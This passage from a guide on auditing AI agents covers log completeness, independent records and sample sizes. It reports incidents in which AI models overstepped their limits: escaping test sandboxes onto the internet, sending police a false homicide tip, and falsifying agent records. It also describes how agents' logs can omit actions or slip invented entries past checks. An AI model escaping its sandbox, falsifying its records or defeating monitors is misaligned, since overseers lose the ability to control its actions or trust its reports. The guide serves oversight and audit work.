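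A conclusion as at a single date is suitable for system settings. For example, an examiner can establish that on 30 September the purchasing system was configured to hold orders above 5,000 euros for approval. Assessing the agent's conduct over the quarter still needs a conclusion that covers the whole period.

Even a check made immediately before a run can become outdated before the run ends. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the evaluation environment automatically shut down the model's target after 24 hours, while the model was still working. The model then searched for the target and ended up on the public internet. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the network isolation before every evaluation and to monitor the run continuously.

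### When the agent changes partway through

A conclusion about a quarter is hard to interpret if the company ran two different agents during it. Suppose the company replaced the purchasing agent's model on 1 September:

| Part of the period | Orders | Exceptions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August, old model | 36,000 | 36 | 0.1% |
| September, new model | 12,000 | 240 | 2% |
| Whole quarter | 48,000 | 276 | 0.6% |

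Neither model had a rate of 0.6%. Someone deciding whether to rely on the agent now would want the September rate, which is more than three times that. If the examiner had tested only July and August, a clean result would have been no evidence about the new model.

A newer model may be better in one situation and worse in another. Anthropic replayed its incidents from moments just before harmful actions and let different models take the next turn. When replayed from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 held back every time. At a decision point from a different incident, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time. One turn in the middle of another model's transcript is a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave in its own runs, but these differences are still a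 good reason not to apply one model's test results to the next.

Changes to the prompt matter too, even when a rule's wording stays the same. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope into replays of the Mythos 5 incident. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and 40% of the time when three of its turns came in between. A company that moves a rule from each order request to the start of a long session may therefore have changed how well the agent follows it.

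New tools and permissions can make new violations possible. If the ordering software rejected everything above 5,000 euros until August and then accepted orders up to 20,000, a perfect record on large orders before the change is evidence about the software rather than the agent. Added safeguards can also work better in some incidents than in others. Anthropic estimated that one of its blocking classifiers would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions in its incident, but only 7% of an internal research model's actions in another.

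Dates alone may not separate the versions, because companies often introduce a new version gradually and run it alongside the old one. In AISI's tests, a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended scope. Some agents went out of scope even with the right instructions, so the fault does not explain every out-of-scope action, but runs with and without it are still different conditions. The examiner should group actions by the version and settings recorded for each one, and use dates only if those records are missing.

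A company may adjust its agent every week, which would divide a quarter into 13 parts, some with too few actions to support a conclusion. But not every change affects every rule. A new template for delivery addresses probably doesn't affect whether the agent obtains approval, so the examiner can combine the parts before and after that change when testing the approval rule. Agents respond to small changes in unexpected ways, though, so it is worth first comparing some results from before and after the change. A new model or a new permission to spend money should always start a new part.

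Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026. By 31 August it had resumed them with sturdier isolation, explicit limits in the prompts and software that blocks attempts to leave the test environment. A single violation rate for January to September would average results from two quite different arrangements.

### Anthropic's successive searches

Anthropic's search for its incidents went wrong while it was assembling the list of transcripts. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. In response, Anthropic began reviewing its own cyber evaluations on 23 July and had identified three incidents by 24 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, gives the population as 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The three incidents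 comprised six runs and affected three organisations. The earliest dated to April, according to the post.

To work quickly, Anthropic had used AI agents to search for the relevant material. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving the early checkpoint of Opus 4.6. The correction added a seventh run and moved the earliest known incident back by three months. If Anthropic had used its July findings to limit later work to the months since April, it would have excluded the January incident.

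Part of the problem was that the list was limited to runs with possible internet access. Until July, neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner, Irregular, knew that a configuration error had left these evaluations connected to the internet, so the list depended on the fact that was in doubt. A list of every run of every evaluation Irregular had built would have avoided this and included all four incidents. This is easier to see in hindsight, but in other reviews too it is better to define the population by something already known, such as the test's supplier and dates, and then look for the suspected condition within it.

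Anthropic next widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

| Count | What it covers | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 | Cyber evaluation runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access | The set that the search missed; work outside cyber evaluations |
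| About 481 million | All transcripts from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, many non-cyber evaluations, training environments, sub-agent logs and more | Non-cyber evaluations beyond those "many"; the separate AISI case |
| About 9.2 million | Transcripts that the first scan flagged for review by Claude | The other 472 million or so, which got only the first scan |

None of these figures is a count of violations, and the 9.2 million are only transcripts with signs of a connection. The figures are also poor denominators. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower, although the wider search found no other incident as severe. The rate fell because Anthropic added hundreds of millions of transcripts with no sign of internet access, where such an incident could hardly have happened.

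The wider search found the four incidents again, but this is only mildly reassuring because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* wrongly reports that finding the incidents required the larger scan. Three came from the 141,006 runs and the fourth from the missed set, all before the larger scan.

The phrase "similar or worse severity" also excluded less severe cases from the September conclusion. On 9 October, a month after reporting the wider search, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four further categories of conduct that the company considers significantly less severe. They include submitting sensitive forms on real websites. In one case, Search Engine Journal reports, on 18 July Claude sent the Philadelphia police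 a false tip about a homicide, and Anthropic discovered it only on 28 September. The September conclusion can still be correct, but it does not show that Claude did nothing else wrong. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*, the review of transcripts continued in October and Anthropic planned to report further cases.

The September assessment did not cover AISI's case. AISI had run those tests in its own research environment, with internet access deliberately switched on, and Anthropic left them for a separate assessment, which it published on 23 October. The September assessment included one run of Mythos 5 that had acted against real outside parties, and adding AISI's nine would have brought the count to ten.

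## Checking that the records are complete and true

Once the population is settled, the rest of the test depends on records written by people or programs. Auditors test such records for occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, and completeness, meaning that the record includes every event it should. The accountancy body ACCA lists both among the assertions in ISA 315, the international standard on assessing the risk of misstatement in accounts.

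Looking up each payment in the agent's log, as when drawing up the population, tests completeness. Looking up each log entry in the payment ledger tests occurrence, which is whether the logged orders happened. Suppose the purchasing agent's log lists 47,900 orders and the ledger lists 48,000. Comparing the totals suggests that 100 orders are missing from the log. Matching the orders one by one shows that 47,700 appear in both records, 300 only in the ledger and 200 only in the log. The log is therefore missing 300 orders, and the 200 may be orders that the company cancelled, orders that never reached a supplier, or entries for things that never happened.

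A log can fail the occurrence test, by recording actions that never happened, without any dishonesty. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar (2026) studied 45 real sessions with coding agents and found that 40 of 3,548 requested file changes (1.1%) never succeeded. A log that records each change as done when the agent requests it would include all 40. The purchasing agent's log has the same weakness if it records an order when the agent presses "buy" rather than when the supplier confirms.

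The record is far more likely to be incomplete if the examiner relies on the agent's closing summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared such summaries with action logs in 5,115 sessions and found that, on average, a summary referred to 9.4% of the actions the agent had carried out. Some omission is inevitable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median summary had four claims. But the summaries left out more in the sessions an examiner would most want to understand, those where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

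Comparing two records finds gaps reliably if the records fail independently. In *DFAH-Bench* (2026), researchers deleted tool calls from the records of 48 small arithmetic runs, then compared the damaged records with those made by the software that carried out the calls. The comparison flagged every deletion and no undamaged record, but it could not have flagged a call missing from both records.

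### What the records have to contain

A record can include every action and still be useless for testing a rule. *Auditable Agents* divides what an examiner needs into five dimensions, each with two measures:

| Dimension | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate: share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity: share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
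| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: share of phases, such as approvals and retries, that the record shows. Gap burden: how many steps, or how much time, the missing phases took |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Structural policy decidability rate: share of rules that the record can settle. Audit detection latency: time from a violation until the record can reveal it |
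| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: share of actions with a full chain back to whoever started them. Attribution chain depth: average length of the chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Integrity strength: a scale from 0 to 3. Verification cost: time needed to check the whole record |

For the purchasing agent, the first two measures work like this:

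Action coverage rate = orders with at least one recorded field ÷ all orders = 47,700 ÷ 48,000 = 99.4%

Record fidelity = average, over the recorded orders, of (necessary fields recorded ÷ necessary fields)

Suppose reconstructing an order takes five fields: supplier, amount, time, item and the need the order was meant to meet. If the log records every field except the need, its fidelity is 80%. But the ban on splitting applies to orders for the same need, so the log can't show whether any order complied with it.

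*Auditable Agents* proves a general result about missing fields. Let F(π) be the set of fields that rule π requires. If a field in F(π) is absent from every recorded step that could help to decide π, then π is undecidable, however many events the log contains. This follows from the definition of decidability, which requires the recorded fields together to include all of F(π). The same omission makes every other rule that needs the field undecidable too.

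The result depends on a strict definition of "decidable", so in practice an examiner can sometimes still settle the question. A supplier whose orders never total more than 5,000 euros in any seven days cannot have received a split order, whatever the needs were. For other suppliers, the examiner has to find the missing field elsewhere, for instance in the purchase requests, or leave the rule undecided.

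Lifecycle coverage matters because the same final action can have different histories. In the paper's example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the message and a person approves the second attempt. If the log shows only the sent email, a reviewer cannot tell this case from a clean first attempt, or from one where the agent kept rewording the message until it passed the check. As the paper acknowledges, the measure cannot by itself distinguish an approval that never happened from one that nobody recorded, because it counts phases that actually occurred.

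Integrity strength is 0 if anyone with access can change the record unnoticed. At level 1 the record is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2 each entry includes a hash of the one before, forming a hash chain, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. At level 3 a digital signature lets outsiders verify the entries without relying on the original system. Companies sometimes sign a log only after a dispute begins. The signature then protects the log from that day on, but it cannot show that nobody edited it earlier.

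The paper calls a system auditable if it reaches chosen thresholds on seven of the ten measures, but it gives no guidance on where to set them. This matters less to an examiner than it seems, because the right threshold depends on the purpose and on which records are missing. A 99.4% coverage rate may be plenty for one purpose but useless if the missing 0.6% are the largest orders. Good recording can also add little delay. Aegis, a tool by some of the same researchers, checks tool calls and writes signed, hash-chained records of them. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call.

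### One email claim, five states of evidence

Zhao tests the claim that every March email with an attachment fell within a grant that a person had approved beforehand. The test uses five invented states of the evidence, each more awkward than the last. The three records are again the agent's log, the authorisation server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any address even though the task involves just one outside lawyer. The auditor cannot tell from the configuration alone whether the claim is true.

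In state B, all three records agree about email tx-19. At 10:02:11 the server logged a person's approval for a particular recipient and attachment. Four seconds later the gateway logged a delivery to that recipient with a matching attachment hash, so this email complied. The claim about March still requires the same kind of match for every other delivery.

State C is tx-23, an email to a press address. The user clicked to confirm it in the agent's chat window, and the gateway delivered it, but the server's log contains no grant for it. If that log is complete for the period when someone could have issued the grant, this email contradicts the claim. The user may still have wanted the email sent, but a click in the agent's own interface is not the approval that the policy requires.

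In State D, neither the agent's log nor the server's log contains a grant for tx-31, but the firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving its storage, and the email falls within that hour. The grant may have existed, so the verdict is undecidable. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, though the auditor should report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

In state E, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and every entry verifies. The log lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log does not cover, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The fourth email stays undecidable until other evidence, such as the gateway's record of which program connected, shows who sent it.

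### Why the agent's own log cannot clear the agent

A small mathematical model underlies the case. The examined party writes its own records and may leave actions out, but never invents any. An independent writer, such as the gateway, is outside the examined party's control and accurately records whatever passes through it. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including the records it produced. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

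The central result is the same-records lemma. If two worlds produce identical records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. The verdict depends only on the records, so it must be the same in both worlds, and either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of them.

Suppose the purchasing agent's log shows two approved orders. The agent may have placed only those two, or it may also have placed a third without approval and not logged it. An examiner who has only the log cannot tell which happened. The examiner can find out from the payment ledger, which contains two payments in the first case and three in the second.

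A claim is easier to disprove than to confirm. If the records show an action that needed a grant, and a complete log of grants contains none for it, the claim must be false, whatever the state of the other records. In the model, nobody records an action that didn't happen, so the action took place, and a complete log would have contained its grant if there had been one.

A verdict of "supported" is harder to justify, and Zhao derives three requirements for it from the lemma. The first is coverage by an independent record. Suppose that in every possible world, one more violating action could occur without changing the independent records. Then even in a world where the claim is true, the examined party could add such an action and leave it out of its log. The claim would become false while all the records stayed the same, so "supported" would never be a safe verdict.

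The independent records must also tie each approval to the details of the action. If they show an approval but not the supplier or amount, the person could have approved a different order and the records would be the same. An approval that only the agent recorded is not enough, for the same reason.

Signatures and hash chains on the examined party's log protect only the entries that exist, so they do not make up for missing coverage. If an action was never logged, every signature is still valid, as happened in state E.

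These requirements are necessary but not sufficient, and the model's assumptions are demanding. Even an accurate gateway does not provide coverage if the agent can bypass it. For example, the purchasing agent could bypass the payment ledger by using a company card that another department reconciles. The model also assumes that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account holder, which is doubtful if the agent can operate a browser where a manager is logged in.

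The assumption that nobody invents entries already fails in practice. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports small-scale falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from agents at OpenAI. This weakens even the easy direction, which is showing that a claim is contradicted. In state C, the proof that the *agent* sent the email comes partly from the agent's own log. If that log could contain invented entries, the examiner would want the gateway to identify the sender before calling the claim contradicted.

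### Testing readers, seals and a second writer

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) tests much of this on working software. It examines records written by the harness, the software that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the transcript. The study began with a search of the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for any record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it, and found none. Three frameworks wrote their own append-only log, and the other thirteen had no such log. A language model did the scoring and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the other. People rechecked some of the study's other scores, but not these. All sixteen frameworks had public source code, so the result may not hold for closed products.

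The researchers then ran five of the harnesses on fourteen short programming tasks, with models from three companies, for a total of 364 runs. They copied 115 of the records and changed each copy in one place, by removing or rewriting something or by adding something that never happened. Three AI models and a panel of twenty people read the originals and the copies separately, and said whether each had been altered.

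| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations partly because it tended to flag records whether or not they had been altered. All three models could generally read the records competently, and from the records alone they correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs. But all three overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations that rested on something beyond the agent's own words.

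A stronger model would probably notice more inconsistencies, but it still could not detect an action removed without a trace, because the remaining record would look exactly like an accurate record of a shorter run. The same-records lemma also applies here, so no examiner can establish completeness just by reading transcripts more carefully.

A hash chain did not expose false records either. Dai and colleagues added one to a harness and made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

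They also found a gap that they had not planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sends several, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model again, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made, yet each looked complete and orderly. An examiner counting an agent's attempts from those records would undercount them, even though no one had falsified anything.

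The method that worked was to have a system outside the harness keep its own record of the same run. This system logged all traffic between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. A program then compared the two records. Items found only in the outside record had been omitted from the harness's record, and items found only in the harness's record had been invented or rewritten.

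For the strictest test, the researchers fixed every comparison rule before making the 84 runs. The checks reported 64 of 66 planted alterations. The check for inventions and rewrites flagged none of the 84 clean records. The check for omissions flagged 15 of them for tool calls that SWE-agent had in fact dropped.

This result depended on knowing the quirks of each log format. In an earlier test on unfamiliar records, the checks detected 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exemptions chosen beforehand, they also flagged 37 of 115 clean originals. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause, a final tool output that the harness never sent back to the model. After the researchers added exemptions, one false alarm remained. An examiner working with a new agent should expect similar false alarms and choose exemptions using records from outside the period under examination.

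The researchers also gave a model the comparison rules and the ledger, and asked it to add false content to the record without being detected. The check caught all 65 attempts that used newly written text. The other 35 copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and all of them passed because the check tested only whether the sentence existed in the ledger. After a small repair, a variant that lets each ledger item match only once caught all 50 attempts in the next round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness. In purchasing, a false log entry that duplicates a real order will likewise match a payment unless each payment can match only one entry.

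A harness can also make the second writer's record false by passing false data to the model. In 14 runs, the researchers changed any failing test results to passing ones before the model or the record received them, so the log of model traffic was false too. The log of processes exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result, because each program's exit code showed that it had failed. A second observation point would also help with the purchasing agent, since the payment ledger shows what the company paid and the suppliers know what they received.

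All tasks lasted seven minutes or less and one research team ran everything, so the detection rates may not hold for an agent that works for days. The design also requires that whoever operates the second writer be trustworthy. To check themselves, the researchers obtained the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and every one matched their ledger exactly.

### Choosing a second writer

A second writer is useful if it records actions at a point they must pass through and is controlled by someone other than the team running the agent. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes observers at five such points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation. Each observer numbers its entries in sequence, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap, such as 1,041 followed by 1,043. The numbering can't reveal an action that bypasses the observers, and the design explicitly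 assumes that none does.

The party that receives an agent's action can also keep the record. Under *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that an agent calls issues a receipt and stores it in a shared log that makes later changes detectable. For the purchasing agent, suppliers would issue the receipts. This avoids relying on the buyer, but the log's operator can still withhold receipts, and a supplier could conspire with the buyer to issue false ones. An empty log could mean either that the agent did nothing or that it acted through services that issue no receipts. *Notarized Agents* sketches regular "heartbeat" receipts as a remedy but does not develop the idea.

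Even a good second record usually reaches the examiner through the company. In the email case, the firm's IT department exports the gateway log and its identity team exports the log of grants. The PCAOB (2025) covers a similar situation in financial audits. For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, auditors who receive external electronic information from a company must understand where it came from and how the company received, kept and processed it, and must also do testing. An agent's examiner could follow the same rule, or avoid much of the problem by downloading the payment records directly from the bank.

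### Missing from where, and as of when

The absence of a record can mean several things, which justify different conclusions. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (Wu and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of absence.

The weakest claim about a missing record is that it is absent from what the examiner retrieved. A search for an approval by order number may find nothing because the approval is filed under the supplier's name. A stronger claim is that the record is absent from the examiner's whole view. This requires grounds to believe that the search covered every available place where an acceptable record could be, including other systems and duplicates. Historical non-receipt means that no acceptable record reached the examiner by its deadline. A record missing today may have arrived on time and been deleted since, so this claim needs a history of what arrived and when.

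The method starts with a list, fixed in advance, of which records are due, from whom and by when. Which records are due depends on what happened. If the payment system refused an order, there should be a refusal record but no supplier's receipt, so the missing receipt is not a gap. But the examiner cannot conclude from a missing receipt that the system refused the order.

The examiner then picks a cutoff, the moment at which the evidence is assessed, and reports one of three results. The evidence is "incomplete" if at least one due record is shown to be missing from everything the examiner can see. It is "complete within scope" if the list of due records is known to leave nothing out and an acceptable record exists for each one due by the cutoff. Otherwise, the result is "unknown".

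Wu and Zhang illustrate the cutoff with a request to disable an account, sent at time 7 on an artificial clock. A record of the final result is due by time 30. At time 31 it has not arrived, so the evidence is incomplete. It arrives at time 40, and an assessment at time 41 finds the evidence complete within scope. Both findings are correct for their cutoffs, but the record was still late. It was created at time 25, but that does not show that the examiner had it by time 30.

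Readers can easily take "complete within scope" to mean more than it does. A company that requires only one record per order can meet this standard with almost no evidence, and complete records can still be false. The scope may also cover only a single attempt. If an agent tried to disable the account several times, an examiner with full evidence about one attempt can't tell whether the evidence about all of them is complete without a reliable list showing how many there were. An examiner of the purchasing agent has the same problem with every order that the ledger cannot show.

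### What the 300 unrecorded orders permit

Suppose the examiner has searched every system that could hold the agent's records for the 300 orders and found none by the cutoff. The examiner can report that the evidence is incomplete, in Wu and Zhang's terms, but cannot infer why. The agent may have acted where no system was logging its actions, the harness may have failed to write the entries, somebody may have lost them, or the company may be withholding them.

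The orders are not a complete blank, because other systems recorded parts of them. Suppose the payment ledger shows the supplier and the amount before tax, and the approval system's log is complete for the quarter. The time of each order and the need behind it are gone. The examiner can still test the three rules from the mandate separately:

| Rule | No violation | Violation | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|
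| Approved supplier | 288: supplier on every version of the list in force that quarter | 3: supplier on no version | 9: supplier joined or left the list partway through |
| Prior approval | 290: no more than 5,000 euros | 4: no approval in the log | 6: approval exists, but may have come after the order |
| No splitting | 120: all orders to that supplier since late June total no more than 5,000 euros | 0 | 180: depends on dates and needs |

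In this example, even without the missing records, the three orders from unapproved suppliers contradict the claim that every order complied, provided the agent placed them. Suppliers' order confirmations might supply the dates and settle most of the 15 undecidable cases under the first two rules. Compliance with the splitting rule will stay largely undecided unless the purchase requests are found.

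If the examiner had found no violations, the evidence could support a claim about only the 47,700 recorded orders, stated alongside the total of 48,000. The examiner should not count the other 300 as compliant just because nobody found a problem, or as violations just because their records are missing. It is also unsafe to assume that they resemble the recorded orders. If 280 of them date from one night when the log's storage was full, a technical fault is plausible, though an agent that could write to that storage could also have filled it. If they are mostly large orders from a few suppliers, the examiner has reason to suspect that someone removed the records selectively.

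At least 300 orders are missing from the agent's log, because the ledger shows 300 that the log does not. Other orders, such as purchases on another department's card, may be missing from both records. The examiner can rule these out only with evidence that every purchase had to pass through the ledger.

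## Choosing how many actions to test, and which

The examiner now has 47,700 orders with usable records and can test all of them, a random sample, or the ones that look most suspicious. Each choice supports a different kind of conclusion.

### Testing everything, sampling and targeting

Testing every order gives an exact count of the exceptions the tests can detect. A program can check every order against the supplier and approval rules, but someone may have to read the purchase requests to check the splitting rule.

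An AI model can do that reading, but it can be expensive. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR's investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts and a message board. They also found AI reviewers more useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is than for catching every case. False alarms also take up people's time. If an AI reviewer wrongly flags 1% of compliant orders, a person has to check nearly 480 of them. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model the same problem for regulators. When people must check what the AI flags and have little time to do so, a partial investment in monitoring can create a backlog instead of deterring violations.

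In a random sample, every order has a known chance of selection. This lets the examiner draw a conclusion about the rate of violations among all 47,700 orders, with a stated risk of being wrong. A sample can't show that no order broke the mandate.

Targeted selection means testing the orders most likely to be bad, such as those just under 5,000 euros, those from new suppliers, and those in runs where the payment system had refused something. It takes the least work to find violations this way, and one is enough to contradict the claim that every order complied. But the violation rate among suspicious orders can't be applied to the rest, and a clean result may only mean that the examiner suspected the wrong orders. Non-random selection also weakens comparisons. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* ran each model on a different, non-random subset of its data and warns that comparisons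 between the models are therefore unreliable.

An examiner can combine random and targeted selection. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding random audits to those triggered by warning signs, because agents may learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

### The sample size for a clean result

Suppose a proportion p of the orders break the mandate. One order picked at random complies with probability 1 − p, and n orders all comply with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, if the population is large. The examiner wants a clean sample to be unlikely when the true rate is p or higher. For a confidence level C, that means:

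(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative, gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Here p is the tolerable rate, the highest rate of violations that the examiner is prepared to leave undetected. At 95% confidence the formula gives:

| Tolerable rate | Orders to test | Violations among 47,700 orders at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2,385 |
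| 1% | 299 | 477 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 48 |

As a shortcut, n is about 3 divided by p. The third column shows that a small clean sample rules out little. After 59 compliant orders, the examiner can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of orders broke the mandate, but there could still be more than 2,000 violations. The 95% describes the method, not the probability that this particular agent complied. If the true violation rate were 5%, about 95 of every 100 such samples would contain at least one violation.

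The formula assumes a large population. For a population of N orders containing D violations, the chance that a sample of n misses all of them is

C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The examiner needs the smallest n that brings this down to 1 − C (here, the confidence level). A close approximation is:

n ≈ [1 − (1 − C)^(1/D)] × [N − (D − 1)/2]

For a tolerable rate of 1% among 47,700 orders, the exact method requires 298 tests, compared with 299 under the simpler formula. The difference is larger for small groups. If only 200 orders exceeded 10,000 euros, the exact method would require 155 tests to rule out two or more violations among them, while the simpler formula would still give 299, which is more than the number of orders in the group.

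### When the sample contains exceptions

If x of the n sampled orders are exceptions, the upper bound on the true rate is the value of p for which x or fewer exceptions would turn up only 5% of the time:

Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 1 − C

For a sample of 299 at 95% confidence:

| Exceptions found | Rate in the sample | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
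| 1 | 0.33% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

A sample of 299 orders supports a tolerable rate of 1% only if it contains no exceptions. An examiner who expects to find one exception should test 473 orders instead. Testing 299 first and another 174 only if an exception appears gives the agent a second chance to pass. If the true rate is 1%, this raises the chance of wrongly accepting it from 5% to about 7.6%, so an examiner who tests in two steps would have to set larger sample sizes at the start.

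### Why ordinary samples miss rare violations

Suppose 12 of the 47,700 recorded orders break the mandate. That is a rate of 0.025%.

| Orders tested at random | Chance of including at least one of the 12 |
|---|---|
| 60 | 1.5% |
| 299 | 7% |
| 2,995 | 54% |
| about 10,500 | 95% |

If there is only one bad order, a 95% chance of finding it requires 95% of the orders, or 45,315.

Tests of routine controls commonly use samples of around 60. Tables that the accountancy firm Patron Accounting attributes to the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, give 59 items for a tolerable deviation rate of 5% and 29 for 10%, both at 95% confidence with no deviations expected. Those rates make sense for a control such as a clerk's signature on invoices, because a missing signature usually does little harm by itself and the auditor has other evidence about the accounts. A control that has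 broken down also tends to fail often enough for a small sample to reveal it.

An agent can follow a rule thousands of times and then do something serious in an unusual situation. If it sends a confidential contract to a stranger, the 47,699 harmless orders don't make up for it. A random sample can easily miss such a rare action. In a review of its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic initially found six runs with incidents among 141,006. A random sample of 299 runs would have had about a 1.3% chance of including at least one of the six, and the sample would have needed about 55,000 runs to have a 95% chance.

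For rare and serious violations, the examiner should run whatever automated check is available on every action and have people follow up on the suspicious ones. A random sample is still useful for estimating how often the agent breaks ordinary rules, but it should not be the main evidence that a rare and serious violation never happened.

### What the auditing standards require

ISA 530, the international standard that auditors follow on sampling, is the obvious place to look for a method. It covers audits of financial statements, so it does not directly govern an examination of an agent. For assurance on other subjects, the IAASB leaves the extent of testing to professional judgement. Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, publishes its own edition, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022). Britain's FRC has an edition with the same requirements on the design and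 size of samples, and the AUASB describes its Australian standard as conforming with ISA 530.

The standard sets no minimum sample size. The auditor can choose the size with a formula or by judgement, but the sample must be large enough to reduce sampling risk to an acceptably low level. Sampling risk is the risk that the auditor reaches a different conclusion from a sample than from testing everything. Non-sampling risk is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any other reason, such as misreading an approval, and it remains even if the examiner tests all 47,700 orders.

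Every item must have a chance of selection. IAASA describes several methods:

- Random selection uses a random number generator.
- Systematic selection takes, for example, every 160th order from a random starting point. It can go wrong if the orders follow a pattern that matches the interval.
- Monetary unit sampling gives larger orders a greater chance of selection. This suits errors in money, but an agent can do serious damage with a 20-euro order.
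- Haphazard selection follows no structured technique. It is not appropriate for statistical sampling, because nobody knows each item's chance of selection.
- Block selection takes a run of neighbouring items, such as one week's orders. Auditors can rarely use it to draw conclusions about a whole population, because neighbouring items tend to resemble each other.

Some selected orders will have no usable records. If the auditor cannot carry out the planned test or a suitable alternative, the standard treats the item as a deviation, so a company cannot improve its result by losing documents. A random sample of 299 from all 48,000 orders would include, on average, about two of the 300 unrecorded ones. If the examiner cannot settle those two by other means and counts them as exceptions, the upper bound rises from 1% to 2.1%. An examiner who reports undecidable orders separately can still give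 this higher figure as a worst case.

A company may describe an exception as a one-off, but the standard allows auditors to treat it as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, after extra work has given them a high degree of certainty that it is not representative of the population. This seems right for agents, because the same model and prompt may produce the same mistake in many runs. If several exceptions share a feature, such as one supplier or one type of purchase, the auditor may decide to test every item with that feature.

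### Stratifying by risk

Stratification means dividing the population into groups and sampling each one separately. The examiner can then test a larger share of the risky orders and still draw a conclusion about the others, as long as the selection within each group is random.

Suppose the examiner divides the 47,700 orders by size and counts a split purchase as one exception, belonging to the order that took the total past the limit:

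| Order size | Orders | Tested | Weight | Exceptions found | Estimated exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5,000 euros | 1,910 | 1,910 | 1 | 38 | 38 |
| 4,000 to 5,000 euros | 3,790 | 379 | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| Below 4,000 euros | 42,000 | 420 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Total | 47,700 | 2,709 | | 47 | 218 |

The weight is the number of orders in the group divided by the number tested, so each tested order below 4,000 euros stands for 100 orders. The weighted estimate is 218 exceptions, or 0.46% of all orders. Dividing the 47 exceptions by the 2,709 tested orders would give 1.7%, almost four times as high, because the examiner deliberately tested a larger share of the risky orders.

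Nearly half of the weighted estimate comes from one order. With one exception in 420, the 95% upper bound for the lowest group is about 1.1%, or roughly 470 orders. The figure for orders above 5,000 euros has no sampling error, so reporting the groups separately as well as together is more informative. IAASA takes the same approach to misstatements in accounts, with auditors projecting each group's results only to that group and then combining the projections.

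### Orders from the same run

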